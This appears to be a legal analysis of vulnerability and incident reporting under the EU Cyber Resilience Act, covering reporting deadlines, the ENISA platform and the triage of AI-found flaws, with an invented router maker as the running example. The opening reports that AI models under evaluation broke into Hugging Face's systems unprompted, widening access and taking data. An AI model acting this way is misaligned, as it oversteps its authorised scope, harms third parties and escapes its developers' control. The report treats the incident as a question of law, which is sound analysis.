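There is little doubt that the attackers in these cases were malicious. In July 2026, however, OpenAI models under evaluation used a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to attack it. Hugging Face had no duty to report this under Article 14, because the duty did not begin until September and systems that a provider runs on its own servers are normally not products under the Act. But an AI system under test could enter a customer's network through the hypothetical router in the same way, and the router's manufacturer would have to decide whether a malicious actor was involved.

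The argument against starts from the wording of Article 3(42), which requires both a malicious actor and a lack of permission. If every unauthorised entry were malicious, the first condition would be superfluous. Malice ordinarily implies an intention to do harm or at least to do wrong, and the developer in this example intended only to measure what its models could do. One could call the models themselves the actor, but would then have to explain what malice means in software. The Act also distinguishes unlawful from malicious acts in Article 14(4), which requires a manufacturer reporting a severe incident to state whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". An unauthorised entry can evidently be unlawful without being malicious. And since a missed report can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, there is a good case for reading the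 duty no more widely than its words allow.

On the other side, the purpose of the reporting duty has little to do with motive. Authorities want to know which flaws are in use so that they can protect other users, and a flaw that an AI system has used in a live network is no safer because the system's developer meant well. Recital 68 does not help the developer much either. It protects testing that promotes the security of the tested system's owner and users, and the router's owner gained nothing from a test it did not know about. Courts also regularly infer intent from behaviour, and an AI system that breaks in, widens its access and takes data behaves like a burglar. A developer that deliberately weakened its models' safeguards, as OpenAI did for its evaluation, has also accepted some risk of such behaviour.

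The second argument has a gap, because a test that falls outside the protection of recital 68 is not necessarily malicious. An entry can also be reckless or accidental, and the Act has no category for that. The Act does not settle the question, but on the text alone, the narrower reading is probably better where the developer can show that the entry was unintended.

The manufacturer will seldom be able to rely on the narrower reading, because it will not know in time who the attacker was. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models broke in on 11 July and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI did not confirm its role until 21 July. Under today's rules, a manufacturer in the same position would have had evidence of a break-in by an unknown intruder and no reason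 to think the intruder harmless. It would have had to send its early warning long before it learned who was responsible. A manufacturer can correct its notification if it later learns something that changes its assessment, and under Article 17(4) notifying does not by itself increase its liability.

The dispute matters more when the AI developer contacts the manufacturer first and explains what happened. The manufacturer then has reliable evidence of the exploitation, but also a reason to doubt that it was malicious. Reporting would still be the safer choice, because an unnecessary notification does little harm compared with the possible fine. Separately, if the AI system entered the manufacturer's own development or update systems, that may be a severe incident under Article 14(3), which the manufacturer must report whether or not anyone acted maliciously.

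### Whether AI-driven attacks leave enough evidence

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the AI agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events. An attacker that tries many things quickly may leave more traces than a patient human intruder. Hugging Face could not tell from these records which model was behind the attack, but this would not have mattered for the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability. The evidence has to show that a malicious actor used the flaw, but need not show who or what the actor was.

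One incident is not much to generalise from, and Hugging Face had an advantage that most manufacturers lack, because the attack took place on its own servers, where it could read the logs. An attack on a home router leaves its traces on the router. Such devices often keep only short logs, which may be lost when the owner switches the router off and on again. The owner may never notice the attack, and the manufacturer learns of it only if the owner, an internet provider or a security firm tells it. Whether the evidence meets the test therefore depends at least as much on the product as on the attacker.

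A manufacturer can detect more attacks by collecting telemetry, the technical data that products send back to their maker. In its FAQs, the Commission mentions telemetry and honeypots as possible ways to become aware of attacks, but adds that the reporting duty does not require manufacturers to use them. This creates an incentive not to monitor, because a company that watches its routers closely will have more to report, while a less attentive competitor can remain unaware without breaking Article 14.

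Evidence of an intrusion may also not point to a particular flaw. If an attacker's AI system has found a vulnerability that nobody else knows about, scanners will not recognise it and it will have no CVE identifier. The invented company may see that an intruder controlled a customer's router without knowing how the intruder got in. The Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that it can take time to establish whether a vulnerability affects a product and whether a malicious actor is exploiting it. The 24 hours do not start until the company is reasonably certain that the intruder got in through a flaw in its router, and not through a stolen password or an infected laptop. Manufacturers will therefore take longest to recognise attacks through flaws that only the attacker knows, although these are the attacks that authorities would most want to hear about early.

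### Whether a flood of AI reports can delay or trigger awareness

A large number of findings does not in itself make a company aware of anything reportable, because a description of a flaw is not evidence of an attack. When several researchers independently find the same flaw with AI, this suggests that criminals could find it too. That is a reason to repair the flaw sooner, but it is not evidence that anyone has exploited it.

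The volume of findings can easily cause delay, though. Suppose the invented company has three engineers, each spending 160 hours a month on this work, and a full check of a finding takes two hours. They can check 240 findings a month. If they work through the 1,000 in order of arrival and the customer's log is at the end of the queue, they will not open it for more than four months. On the wording of Article 14, the company was arguably unaware all that time, since nobody there knew. But the Commission expects an immediate assessment, and a company whose queue made this impossible would struggle to persuade an authority that its ignorance was innocent.

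Checking messages for signs of an attack takes far less time than confirming a flaw. At two minutes each, the 1,000 messages would take about 33 hours, less than one engineer's working week. The reader only has to notice whether a message mentions a real victim, includes a log, names malware or refers to attacks elsewhere. Those few messages go straight to an engineer, and the rest can wait in the ordinary queue. Messages from a CSIRT should also be treated as urgent, because Article 15(4) requires a CSIRT to inform the manufacturer when somebody else notifies the CSIRT of an actively exploited vulnerability in the product.

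AI-written reports make this first reading harder because a language model can claim without any basis that attackers are "actively exploiting" a flaw. The manufacturer has to look into the claim, but an unsupported statement would hardly give it reasonable certainty that attackers are exploiting the flaw. In its draft guidance, the Commission similarly says that a manufacturer has to investigate reports that a flaw is exploitable and confirm them for its own product.

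The company might also let an AI system do the first reading. If the system flags a customer's log on Sunday and nobody looks until Monday, it is unclear when the company became aware. The Commission's test requires the manufacturer to have made an assessment and reached a degree of certainty, so an automatic flag that an engineer still has to check looks more like the suspicious event that begins the assessment. The company's position would be weaker if it had authorised the software to classify cases by itself, because it could then hardly claim that no assessment had taken place.

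Old findings can also make a company aware sooner. In the Monday example, the engineer needed five hours to connect the customer's log with the network name field. If an outside researcher had already described that flaw, and the company had stored the description where the engineer could search for it, this might have taken minutes.

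## Filing a report, and what the authorities do with it

The procedure for reporting an actively exploited vulnerability is short, but a company that first uses it on the day of an attack can easily lose several of its 24 hours setting up accounts and filling in forms.

### Which CSIRT, and who files

The manufacturer has to work out which country's CSIRT should receive the report. Under Article 14(7) of the Act, it is the CSIRT of the country where the company mostly makes decisions about the cybersecurity of its products. If that country cannot be determined, it is the CSIRT of the country where the company has its EU establishment with the most employees. If the invented router company has its head office in Vienna but a team in Brno decides how to deal with security flaws, it should report to the Czech CSIRT, even if most of its staff and customers are Austrian.

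A manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU notifies the CSIRT in the first country that applies, in this order: the country of the authorised representative acting for the most of its products, the country of the importer handling the most, the country of the distributor handling the most, and the country with the most users. ENISA warns that a notification sent to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, and the company would then have to file again. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026), ENISA named the national teams only on 4 September, a week before the reporting duty began.

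"Assigned representatives" file the reports. They need not have any connection to the authorised representative just mentioned. Each needs a personal account on EU Login, the sign-in system for EU websites, with two-factor authentication. A manufacturer has one primary representative, who can invite up to 20 secondary ones. The CSIRT checks that each representative acts for the company, but a representative can submit up to 20 notifications before this check becomes compulsory.

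ENISA advises companies to register only when they have something to report, which spares the CSIRTs from validating unused accounts. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) calls this sensible for the national teams but awkward for a company working against a 24-hour deadline. A company can compromise by creating its EU Login accounts in advance and registering later. Only the author of a draft can see it, so a colleague who takes over on the next shift has to start again unless the first person has submitted something.

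### The three stages, with dates

Suppose the invented company becomes reasonably certain at 14:00 on Monday 7 December 2026 that criminals have used the flaw in the settings page on a customer's router. It releases a fix on 17 December.

| Stage | Latest time | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tuesday 8 December, 14:00 | The product and affected versions, a short summary, when the company became aware, and the EU countries where it knows the router is available |
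| Vulnerability notification | Thursday 10 December, 14:00 | The general nature of the flaw and of the exploit, what the company has done, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
| Final report | Thursday 31 December | A description of the flaw with its severity and impact, details of the update, and anything the company knows about the attacker |

The Act itself specifies only one item for the early warning, the list of countries, and the rest comes from the platform's form. Daniel Thompson, who runs the software company CrabNebula, said in the podcast episode *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026) that the form has thirty fields. ENISA's (2026) glossary for the platform lists 29 fields for an exploited vulnerability, but at most eight are compulsory on the first day, and the platform fills in one of those, the manufacturer's name, automatically.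 The company does not have to explain how the attack works until the second stage.

The first two deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware. They are outer limits, because Article 14 also requires each report "without undue delay". A company that has the facts on Monday evening should not wait until Tuesday afternoon to file. It can update its filing until it submits the final report. If it has filed by mistake, it can ask the CSIRT to invalidate the report.

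The final report is due 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available", and it is unclear whether a workaround starts that period. Suppose the company tells owners on 10 December how to stop devices on the Wi-Fi network from opening the settings page. That is a mitigating measure in the ordinary sense, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), which governs how CSIRTs share reports, gives user guidance as an example of a risk mitigation measure. On this reading, the final report is due on 24 December. But the report must give details of the security update or other corrective measures, which suggests that the drafters had an actual remedy in mind. The invented company's fix is out by 17 December, so it can avoid the question by filing by 24 December. A company that has published a workaround but is still months from a fix can't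 do this, and would do well to ask its CSIRT.

For severe incidents, only the deadline for the final report is different. If the company discovers at the same hour on Monday that an intruder has placed malicious code in its update channel, the early warning and the fuller notification are due at the same times as before. The early warning must also state whether the company suspects unlawful or malicious acts. The final report is due one month after the company submits the fuller notification, whether or not it has finished repairing the damage. If it files that notification on Thursday 10 December, the report is due by 10 January 2027. The report must cover the incident's severity and impact, its likely cause and the measures still under way.

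### Informing users

Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident and to explain what they can do to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours, but if the manufacturer does not inform users in good time, the CSIRTs may do so themselves.

A maker of home routers seldom knows who its users are. Recital 67, which concerns severe incidents, mentions publishing the information on a website and contacting users directly where the manufacturer can do so and the risk justifies it. The invented company could post a notice on its website and in the phone app for managing the router. Owners who use neither would probably hear of the attack from the press, or not at all.

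Telling users early can conflict with keeping the flaw secret until there is a fix. Thompson argued that a company under attack sometimes has good reason not to tell the whole world, and mentioned that it can ask the authorities to hold information back. Bressers, a security specialist, strongly disagreed. He argued that secrecy no longer has a purpose once attackers are using a flaw, because a company without a fix can still give customers workarounds and tell them how to recognise an attack. The text of the Act supports Bressers. Its provisions on delay concern what one CSIRT passes to others and what ENISA may see, and none of them suspends the duty to inform users. A manufacturer has some choice over how much to reveal. The invented company could tell owners to restrict access to the settings page without explaining which field is at fault.

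### The platform since September

According to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), ENISA published the platform's address on 10 September and opened the site on schedule the next day, though several things were missing.

A company had to type every notification into the form because there was no machine interface for connecting its own systems. This matters little for compulsory reports, since the hypothetical company would probably have only a handful to file.

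Voluntary reporting was also missing. ComplexDiscovery found that ENISA's tender, worth up to €11 million over four years, had asked for it from the start. ENISA later said it would come after 11 September, then postponed it without setting a date.

The missing awareness field, which ENISA promised in its glossary for the next release, also affects the platform's reminders. The platform shows the second deadline as 48 hours after the early warning. If the invented company sends its early warning at 18:00 on Monday, the platform shows the next report as due at 18:00 on Wednesday, which is harmless because the legal deadline is 20 hours later, at 14:00 on Thursday. But if the company is late and sends the warning at 20:00 on Tuesday, the platform shows 20:00 on Thursday, six hours after the legal deadline. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (2026) also describes the second deadline as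 48 hours after the early warning, so companies should calculate it themselves from the Act.

ENISA has since updated the software at least twice. Version 1.2.1, of 20 October, gave ENISA's users a new way to invite secondary representatives. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page announces version 1.3, of 4 November, without listing what changed. ENISA's FAQ of 15 October still described a platform available only in English, with no machine interface, no voluntary reports and the uncorrected counter.

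If the platform fails, ENISA tells manufacturers to wait until it works again and then file. They may telephone or write to their CSIRT in the meantime, but that does not replace the filing. Nothing in the Act pauses the 24-hour deadline during an outage (cyberresilienceact.eu). An authority would be unlikely to punish a company for ENISA's outage, but the company should keep evidence of the failed attempt. Contacting the CSIRT directly is an easy way to create some.

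ENISA's platform pages give no figures for the number of notifications since September. The Act does not require a running count, only a technical report on trends every two years, the first due by 11 September 2028. The German government has drawn up a first assessment. The German technology news site heise online (2026) reported on 1 December that the reporting processes were running but that gaps remained in capacity and in the bodies that test products.

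The US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, kept by CISA, gives some idea of how many reports to expect. It held 1,695 entries on 4 September, including 19 added in the preceding ten days, or about two a day. The EU could receive more, since its reporting duty also covers obscure products that no American agency has reason to list. It could also receive fewer, because many manufacturers will never learn of attacks on their products.

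### Who else sees a report

The coordinating CSIRT must pass each report without delay to the CSIRTs of the other countries where the manufacturer says the product is available. Somebody has to do this by hand, and according to ENISA's *CRA SRP guidance* (2026), the other CSIRTs see a notification only after the coordinating CSIRT forwards it. The manufacturer's list of countries therefore determines which CSIRTs receive the warning. If the invented company forgets that a distributor also sells its router in Portugal, the Portuguese CSIRT may not receive the report. The CSIRTs also give their market surveillance authorities the information those authorities need.

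The coordinating CSIRT may delay passing a report on, but it does not have to. The delegated regulation, in force since May 2026, allows a delay because of the content of the report only if two tests are met. The risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits even with restrictions on who may see the report, and one of these conditions must apply:

- The manufacturer expects an effective measure, such as an update or guidance for users, within 72 hours.
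- The report contains enough information for somebody to build an exploit, particularly where the flaw is easy to find and use.
- The CSIRT can share enough of the report for the others to protect their countries without the rest.
- The CSIRT is acting as the intermediary in a coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to release the information.

The CSIRT may also withhold a report from another CSIRT that has had a security incident or seems unable to keep the information confidential. It may stop sharing reports through the platform if the platform has been compromised.

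In the router example, the 72-hour condition is not yet met on 8 December, because the fix is still nine days away, but the second condition might be. An attacker needs only to type a carefully chosen network name, so a notification that describes the flaw in any detail is close to being an exploit. The Czech CSIRT could hold the notification back until 17 December if restricting who may read it would not reduce the risk enough.

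The Commission expected such reports to be rare. The regulation's fourth recital describes information that lets people with limited skills build an exploit without further research. AI makes this less rare, because models that miss a flaw unaided can find it from a precise description, as Semgrep's tests showed. A report that would have helped only a specialist in 2024 may now help anyone with access to a good model, so a growing share of notifications could qualify for delay under the regulation's wording. If CSIRTs often delayed notifications, other countries would receive late warnings about the flaws that are easiest to exploit.

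ENISA normally receives the full report at the same time as the CSIRT. It receives less only if the manufacturer marks one of three conditions in the 72-hour notification: that the flaw is not known to have been exploited in any other country, that sharing the report would harm the essential interests of the Member State concerned, or that sharing it would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the exploit and that the manufacturer has raised security grounds. If ENISA sees a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the CSIRT release the rest.

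Very little of this becomes public. ENISA adds the vulnerability to the European Vulnerability Database once a fix or another measure is available, but only if the flaw is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. The invented router's flaw therefore could not appear there as a result of the report before 17 December, unless an earlier workaround counted as a measure. The database also holds vulnerabilities from other sources, and according to recital 66 it will help manufacturers detect known exploitable vulnerabilities in their products. It does not show who reported what and when. According to ComplexDiscovery, the American catalogue is still the nearest thing to a dated public record of exploitation.

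### A store of unpatched flaws

In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, several dozen security specialists objected to the reporting duty in an open letter. Under the Commission's 2022 proposal, manufacturers would have had to send details of an exploited flaw within 24 hours, usually before a fix existed. The signatories argued that dozens of government bodies would share a live collection of unpatched vulnerabilities. They warned that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal it, that governments might use it for surveillance, and that companies might become reluctant to cooperate with researchers. They asked legislators to drop the duty, or else to forbid authorities to use the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, require reports only after a fix or other mitigation was available, and exclude good-faith research.

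Legislators accepted part of this. The early warning no longer has to include technical details. Recital 68 excludes good-faith research. The coordinating CSIRT can delay sharing, ENISA's access can be restricted, and Article 16(5) requires strict protocols and need-to-know access for flaws without a remedy. But legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, and Articles 14 to 17 do not ban using reports for intelligence work.

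The main reply to the objection is that the reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers already use, so a thief who broke into the platform would mostly find what some other criminal knows. This argument is good but incomplete, since a flaw that one group uses quietly against a few targets becomes far more dangerous when many groups have it. How much a thief could take also depends on how many flaws are awaiting a fix. If two reports arrived a day and each fix took ten days, as in the router example, there would be about twenty. Those would be valuable to a thief, but there would be far fewer of them than the signatories suggest, and most reports on the newest cases would contain little detail.

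A brief summary is more useful to an attacker than it was in 2023. If it names the product, the version and the function under attack, an attacker can direct an AI system to that function, and the system can search one function much more thoroughly than a whole program. The protection that legislators gained by moving the details to the 72-hour stage has therefore probably weakened.

ENISA must manage the platform's security risks and inform the CSIRTs and the Commission of any incident that affects it. Before launch, ENISA tested the platform with national CSIRTs and selected manufacturers. AISLE (2026), which sells AI-based code analysis, announced in September that it had reviewed the platform's code and would keep checking it. The company's press release gives little information about how secure the code is.

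ENISA's July paper on frontier AI also lists vulnerability disclosures and incident reports among the data held by European authorities that could help to train defensive AI systems, subject to anonymisation, access controls and a clear legal basis. The signatories in 2023 were worried about spies and thieves. A training set would also be one more copy to protect, and language models can sometimes reproduce their training data.

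### Whether the authorities can cope

In the same paper, ENISA acknowledges that it and the national CSIRTs may need more capacity to manage a large wave of newly discovered vulnerabilities. It also warns that simultaneous surges in incidents could exceed what a country can handle. It asks how a CSIRT should set priorities when every incident in the queue meets the legal threshold, and recommends that governments plan extra staff for emergencies and rehearse handling several incidents at once. The warning about surges covers compulsory incident reporting in general, including under the NIS 2 Directive, and not just the Single Reporting Platform. However, the same national teams often handle both NIS 2 reports and those filed through the platform.

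Compulsory reports under the Act are unlikely to overwhelm the CSIRTs at the ordinary rate. At two reports a day, each CSIRT would have only two a day to read, even if every report went to all 27 countries. But if, within a week, attackers exploited one library in the products of 200 manufacturers, the CSIRTs would receive 200 reports, each with its own deadlines, and would have to forward each of them by hand. The Commission's narrow reading of the component rule reduces that danger, but it also means the authorities learn less.

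ENISA has also taken on work that is unrelated to attacks and grows with the number of flaws. It is a CVE Numbering Authority, which means it can issue CVE identifiers, and it offers to help manufacturers who have reported a flaw to obtain one. It also contacts them to agree when the flaw can go into the European Vulnerability Database. Both tasks involve correspondence about individual flaws, which is a modest amount of work for a few hundred reports a year. But if ENISA took on even 1% of the new CVEs that VulnCheck has counted worldwide this year, it would have more than 900 to handle.

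The Commission's answer is the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), document COM(2026) 577 of 7 July. Three of its nine key actions bear on the handling of vulnerabilities:

| Key action | What the plan promises | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ENISA issues guidance on protection against AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work | From the third quarter of 2026 |
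| 5 | The Commission, Member States, ENISA and industry adapt existing vulnerability-management practices and tools to AI | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| 6 | ENISA launches a pilot campaign to help open-source projects fix flaws | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

The fifth action matters most here. Under it, ENISA is to make the platform and the European Vulnerability Database fit for AI-assisted discovery and, with the Member States, connect them better with national and global databases. The Commission also wants Member States to update their national policies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and manufacturers and users to have EU-wide guidance on which flaws to fix first. These aims are sensible, but progress is hard to check because the fourth and fifth actions have a starting date but no deadline. The plan also assigns no money or staff to the fifth.

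ENISA has upgraded the platform since the plan appeared, but the work seemed unfinished in mid-October. The platform still lacked a machine interface and could not take voluntary reports, the two functions it would need most if findings arrived in large numbers. The pilot in the sixth action still had until the end of December.

### Voluntary reports, and AI findings in bulk

Voluntary reporting under Article 15 is how AI findings could reach the platform in bulk, because it is open to researchers and AI companies and covers vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. A voluntary report creates no new obligations for whoever sends it. The CSIRTs process voluntary reports under the same sharing rules as compulsory ones, but may deal with the compulsory ones first.

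Strictly, the Article covers vulnerabilities, so a company should confirm a finding before sending it. People can still send unconfirmed findings, and a reporter who believes an AI system's output may not realise that it is unconfirmed. Until the platform accepts voluntary reports, anyone who is not a manufacturer has to contact a national CSIRT directly. ENISA warns that a report they file on the platform may be marked invalid.

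The lack of a machine interface has kept the number of reports down. At ten minutes per form, one person would have needed about 21 working weeks to send ENISA the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers. With a machine interface, it would have taken an afternoon, and the remaining work would have fallen on the people who read the reports. Article 15(3) lets a CSIRT process voluntary reports last, but it must still process them, and a report left until last may contain the first sign of an attack.

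Reporting also has benefits. An authority that received reports on many products could notice that the same flaw affects forty manufacturers, which none of them could see alone. It could also warn hospitals or power companies to protect a device before any attacker found the flaw. But these benefits depend on people reading the reports and checking that the flaws are real, and human checking is already scarce elsewhere.

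Bulk voluntary reporting would also revive the objection raised in 2023, in a stronger form. Up to 4,458 of Anthropic's 5,087 flaws were still open, whereas compulsory reporting might leave about twenty exploited flaws on the platform at any one time. Most of the 4,458 would be flaws that no attacker is known to have used, so supporters could no longer reply that criminals already know about them. Before ENISA opens the platform to such reports, it could ask senders to leave out technical details until a fix exists, or to report only flaws that affect several manufacturers. Article 14(10) allows the Commission to specify the format and procedure of voluntary notifications by implementing act, so it could make either rule binding, though either would bring in less information than Article 15 invites people to send.

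## Receiving, sorting and fixing large numbers of findings

The invented router company has to report one flaw to the authorities, but it also has to deal with the rest of its 1,000 findings. From 11 December 2027, it will have to meet the eight duties for handling vulnerabilities in Annex I, Part II, of the Act, which include receiving reports and publishing what it has fixed.

### Which routers the duties cover

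Before that date, the Act does not oblige a manufacturer to repair anything. The invented company still has some obligations, because a Wi-Fi router must already meet cybersecurity requirements under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which concern network harm, personal data and fraud. But the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026) gives vulnerability handling as an example of a risk that a certificate under the directive may not cover.

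Routers sold before December 2027 stay exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Even then, only the modified part has to comply, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group that commented on the final guidance. These distinctions will probably matter little to a company that writes one update for all its routers, since it would gain nothing by keeping separate inboxes for vulnerability reports about exempt and non-exempt routers.

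The duties end with the support period. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, notes that buyers must be able to see the end date, at least as a month and year, when they buy. The company need not repair flaws found after that date, but it must still report attacks that use them.

### The duties in working order

The router's instructions must name a single point of contact for reporting vulnerabilities and say where to find the company's disclosure policy (Annex II, point 2). The company must publish and enforce this policy. The policy can ask senders to identify the affected version, list the steps to reproduce the problem and say whether a person has checked the AI system's output. The company should not discard every report that lacks these details, because it must have procedures for processing potential vulnerabilities and some careless reports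 will be correct.

The company must also know what is in its product. The software bill of materials has to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components the company itself chose to include. If the router contains a web server and the web server contains a compression library, the company need only list the web server. But if it lists only the web server, it will not find the library in its list when somebody publishes a flaw in that library. The company doesn't have to show the list to users, but a market surveillance authority can demand it if necessary to check compliance.

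The company must regularly run "effective" tests on the product, a term that Part II does not define. The company must then establish which findings are real, and the Commission accepts in its draft guidance that this may take some time.

Manufacturers must remedy confirmed flaws without delay and, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from new features. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) says a manufacturer may combine the two if the remedy itself changes how the product works, for example by switching off a vulnerable interface that duplicates others. Manufacturers must distribute updates securely and free of charge, with a message telling users what to do. If an owner turns off automatic updates and never installs the update, the manufacturer is not responsible under the Act.

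Under Article 13(10), a manufacturer that has substantially modified its software may fix only the latest version if users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without other costs. Schutzwerk explains that new hardware is such a cost, while ordinary testing and configuration are not. If the latest software won't run on a 2028 model of the hypothetical router, owners of that model must still receive security updates for the newest version that does.

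The duty to describe a flaw publicly begins once a security update is available, so a flaw that the company decides not to fix may never be made public. Annex II, point 5, partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to mention known circumstances of use that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. That could cover a warning against exposing the settings page to the internet, but it falls far short of requiring a list of unrepaired flaws.

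### Sorting the 1,000 findings

All the numbers in this example are invented. The 1,000 findings now include duplicates, because several researchers ran similar AI systems on the same software.

| Step | Findings or flaws that pass | What to check | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 600 | Whether two findings have the same cause in the same code | Every sender, the date of each report and any publication deadline |
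| Reproduce | 240 | Whether the flaw appears on a real router with the current software | The version, the steps and the result, including failures |
| Check the shipped configuration | 60 | Whether the router runs the code, and what access an attacker needs | The reason for calling a flaw unexploitable, and the settings this depends on |
| Check exposure | 6 of the 60 | Whether an attacker can reach the flaw from the internet without a login | The service involved and how the engineer tested it |
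| Look for attacks | 1 of the 60 | Customer messages, logs and public reports | The evidence, and when the company became reasonably certain |

Removing duplicates saves the most work for the least effort, but a company can make two mistakes. The first is to merge findings that only look identical. For example, one finding may concern the router's network name field and another the guest network's name field. The two fields may pass through different code, so a company that merges the findings may fix one field and leave the other vulnerable. The second mistake is to delete the extra copies of a finding. Each sender may have their own publication deadline, and the company has to work to the shortest. From January, deadlines under Anthropic's new policy can be as short as 30 days.

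Of the 600 distinct findings, the engineers reproduce 240, or 40%, which is near the top of the range for curl's unreviewed batch. Some of the other 360 may still be real, because a test router with factory settings won't show a flaw that appears only when the owner has set up a guest network. The engineers should therefore note what they tried, so that a colleague can reopen a case if another sender supplies better instructions.

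The next step removes 180 real flaws that nobody can exploit on the router as sold. The Commission's FAQs describe such a flaw in a Wi-Fi router. A software library in the router contains a buffer overflow, an error that lets input spill into memory meant for something else, but the router never calls the faulty functions. The manufacturer may be expected to document the flaw and remove the library in its next regular release, but may decide against a dedicated update.

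Those 180 flaws remain vulnerabilities under the Act, and the company has to document them. Its judgement that they are harmless can also become wrong. A later update may start using the library, or owners may switch on a feature that was off by default. Attackers can also use one flaw to get past a check that made another look unreachable. The company should therefore record in each entry what the judgement depends on, and review the entry when that changes.

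Anyone on the internet can reach six of the 60 exploitable flaws. The flaw that criminals are using, in the settings page, isn't one of them, because an attacker has to reach that page from inside the home network. The criminals did so through the browser of someone at home who had opened a malicious web page. A company that sorted by exposure alone would have put the only flaw under attack among the 54 less urgent ones. The search for attacks is last in the table only because it leaves the fewest flaws. The company has to do it first, by reading every message quickly on arrival, and repeat it whenever new evidence comes in.

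The work would take far too long if the engineers finished each of the other steps for the whole batch before starting the next. Reproducing 600 findings at two hours each would take 1,200 hours, or two and a half months for the company's three engineers. Repairing and testing the 60 exploitable flaws at 20 hours each would take another 1,200 hours. The batch would occupy the team for five months, and the next month's findings would already have arrived.

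Findings normally identify the code they concern, so the engineers can pick out the ones in internet-facing code before reproducing any. If there are 50 of these, the three engineers can check them in under a week and start repairing the six that need it while the other 550 findings wait.

### CVSS, EPSS and VEX

Companies usually sort flaws with the help of standard scores. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, maintains the two best known.

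The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Whoever scores the flaw answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs a password, and how much the attacker could read, change or disable. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives anybody on the internet full control without a password scores 9.8. If the attacker has to be on the same local network, the score is 8.8. The six exposed flaws in the invented router could therefore score 9.8, and the flaw under attack 8.8.

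That example shows the main limit of CVSS. Its base score describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. CVSS has optional metrics for current attacks and the user's own environment, but published scores usually leave them out. A flaw in a library is also scored for the library in general, so the score is the same even for a router that never runs the faulty code.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It covers only flaws that already have a published CVE identifier, so it can't score most of the company's findings, which are still confidential. It is useful for known flaws in components, but low probabilities for individual flaws can add up to a considerable risk. If a product contained 59 published flaws, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that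 attackers would try to exploit at least one of them within 30 days would be about 45%, assuming the attempts were independent.

VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a machine-readable statement about whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The manufacturer chooses one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For the unused library, the invented company would choose "not affected" and give the reason. A hotel chain whose scanner has found the library in its routers can then ignore the alert.

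A VEX statement is only the manufacturer's claim, and it applies only to the versions it names. If the company let an AI system write 180 "not affected" statements that nobody checked, each wrong one would give customers a false reason to ignore a real flaw. The Act does not require VEX, but the company has to make the same judgement anyway, and recording it as VEX takes little extra work.

### What "without delay" means for the other 59

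The company must report and repair the flaw that criminals are using. If it receives the other 59 exploitable flaws after 11 December 2027, it must address them "without delay", which the Commission reads as a duty to act on each flaw as quickly as its risk warrants. That action may not involve a patch.

The Commission's FAQs describe two cases besides the unused library. In the first, remote attackers can run their own code on a smart home hub and so control other devices in the house. The manufacturer may have to supply a patch immediately. In the second, an attacker can misuse an office printer only by breaking its seal, taking it apart and soldering to the circuit board, so documenting the flaw and advising users may be enough. For flaws between these extremes, a manufacturer might publish a workaround first and a software update later. In exceptional cases, it may have to recall the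 product because a very serious flaw has no adequate remedy.

The final guidance does not set a timetable for fixing flaws. The Commission approved it in July but will formally adopt it only when all the language versions are ready, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. The law firm Freshfields reports that neither the guidance nor a playbook that ENISA wrote mainly for smaller manufacturers requires companies to fix every known flaw at once or in a fixed order. The playbook gives manufacturers four options for each flaw: fix it now, reduce the risk by other means, accept it for a defined period, or defer it with a documented reason.

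A European standard on vulnerability handling could offer firmer guidance. The European standards bodies were due to finish it by 31 October 2026, after the Commission proposed moving the deadline back two months. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. The Journal had cited no standard under the Act by late July (cyberresilienceact.eu). Until it does, the company has to describe its own solutions in its technical documentation. It could base them on two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosure and ISO/IEC 30111 on handling, which describe the steps but leave the deadlines to the company.

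The invented company has to set its own deadlines and be able to defend them. For the six exposed flaws, it could switch off the affected service within days, if owners can do without it, and release repairs within two or three weeks. At 20 hours each, the remaining 53 would take the whole team more than two months, so it could spread them over several monthly updates, starting with the worst. For each of these, it needs to record a date, a reason and who agreed to the wait. Nothing in the Act confirms these periods, but the record would let the company show an authority that it ordered repairs by risk rather than by when the findings arrived.

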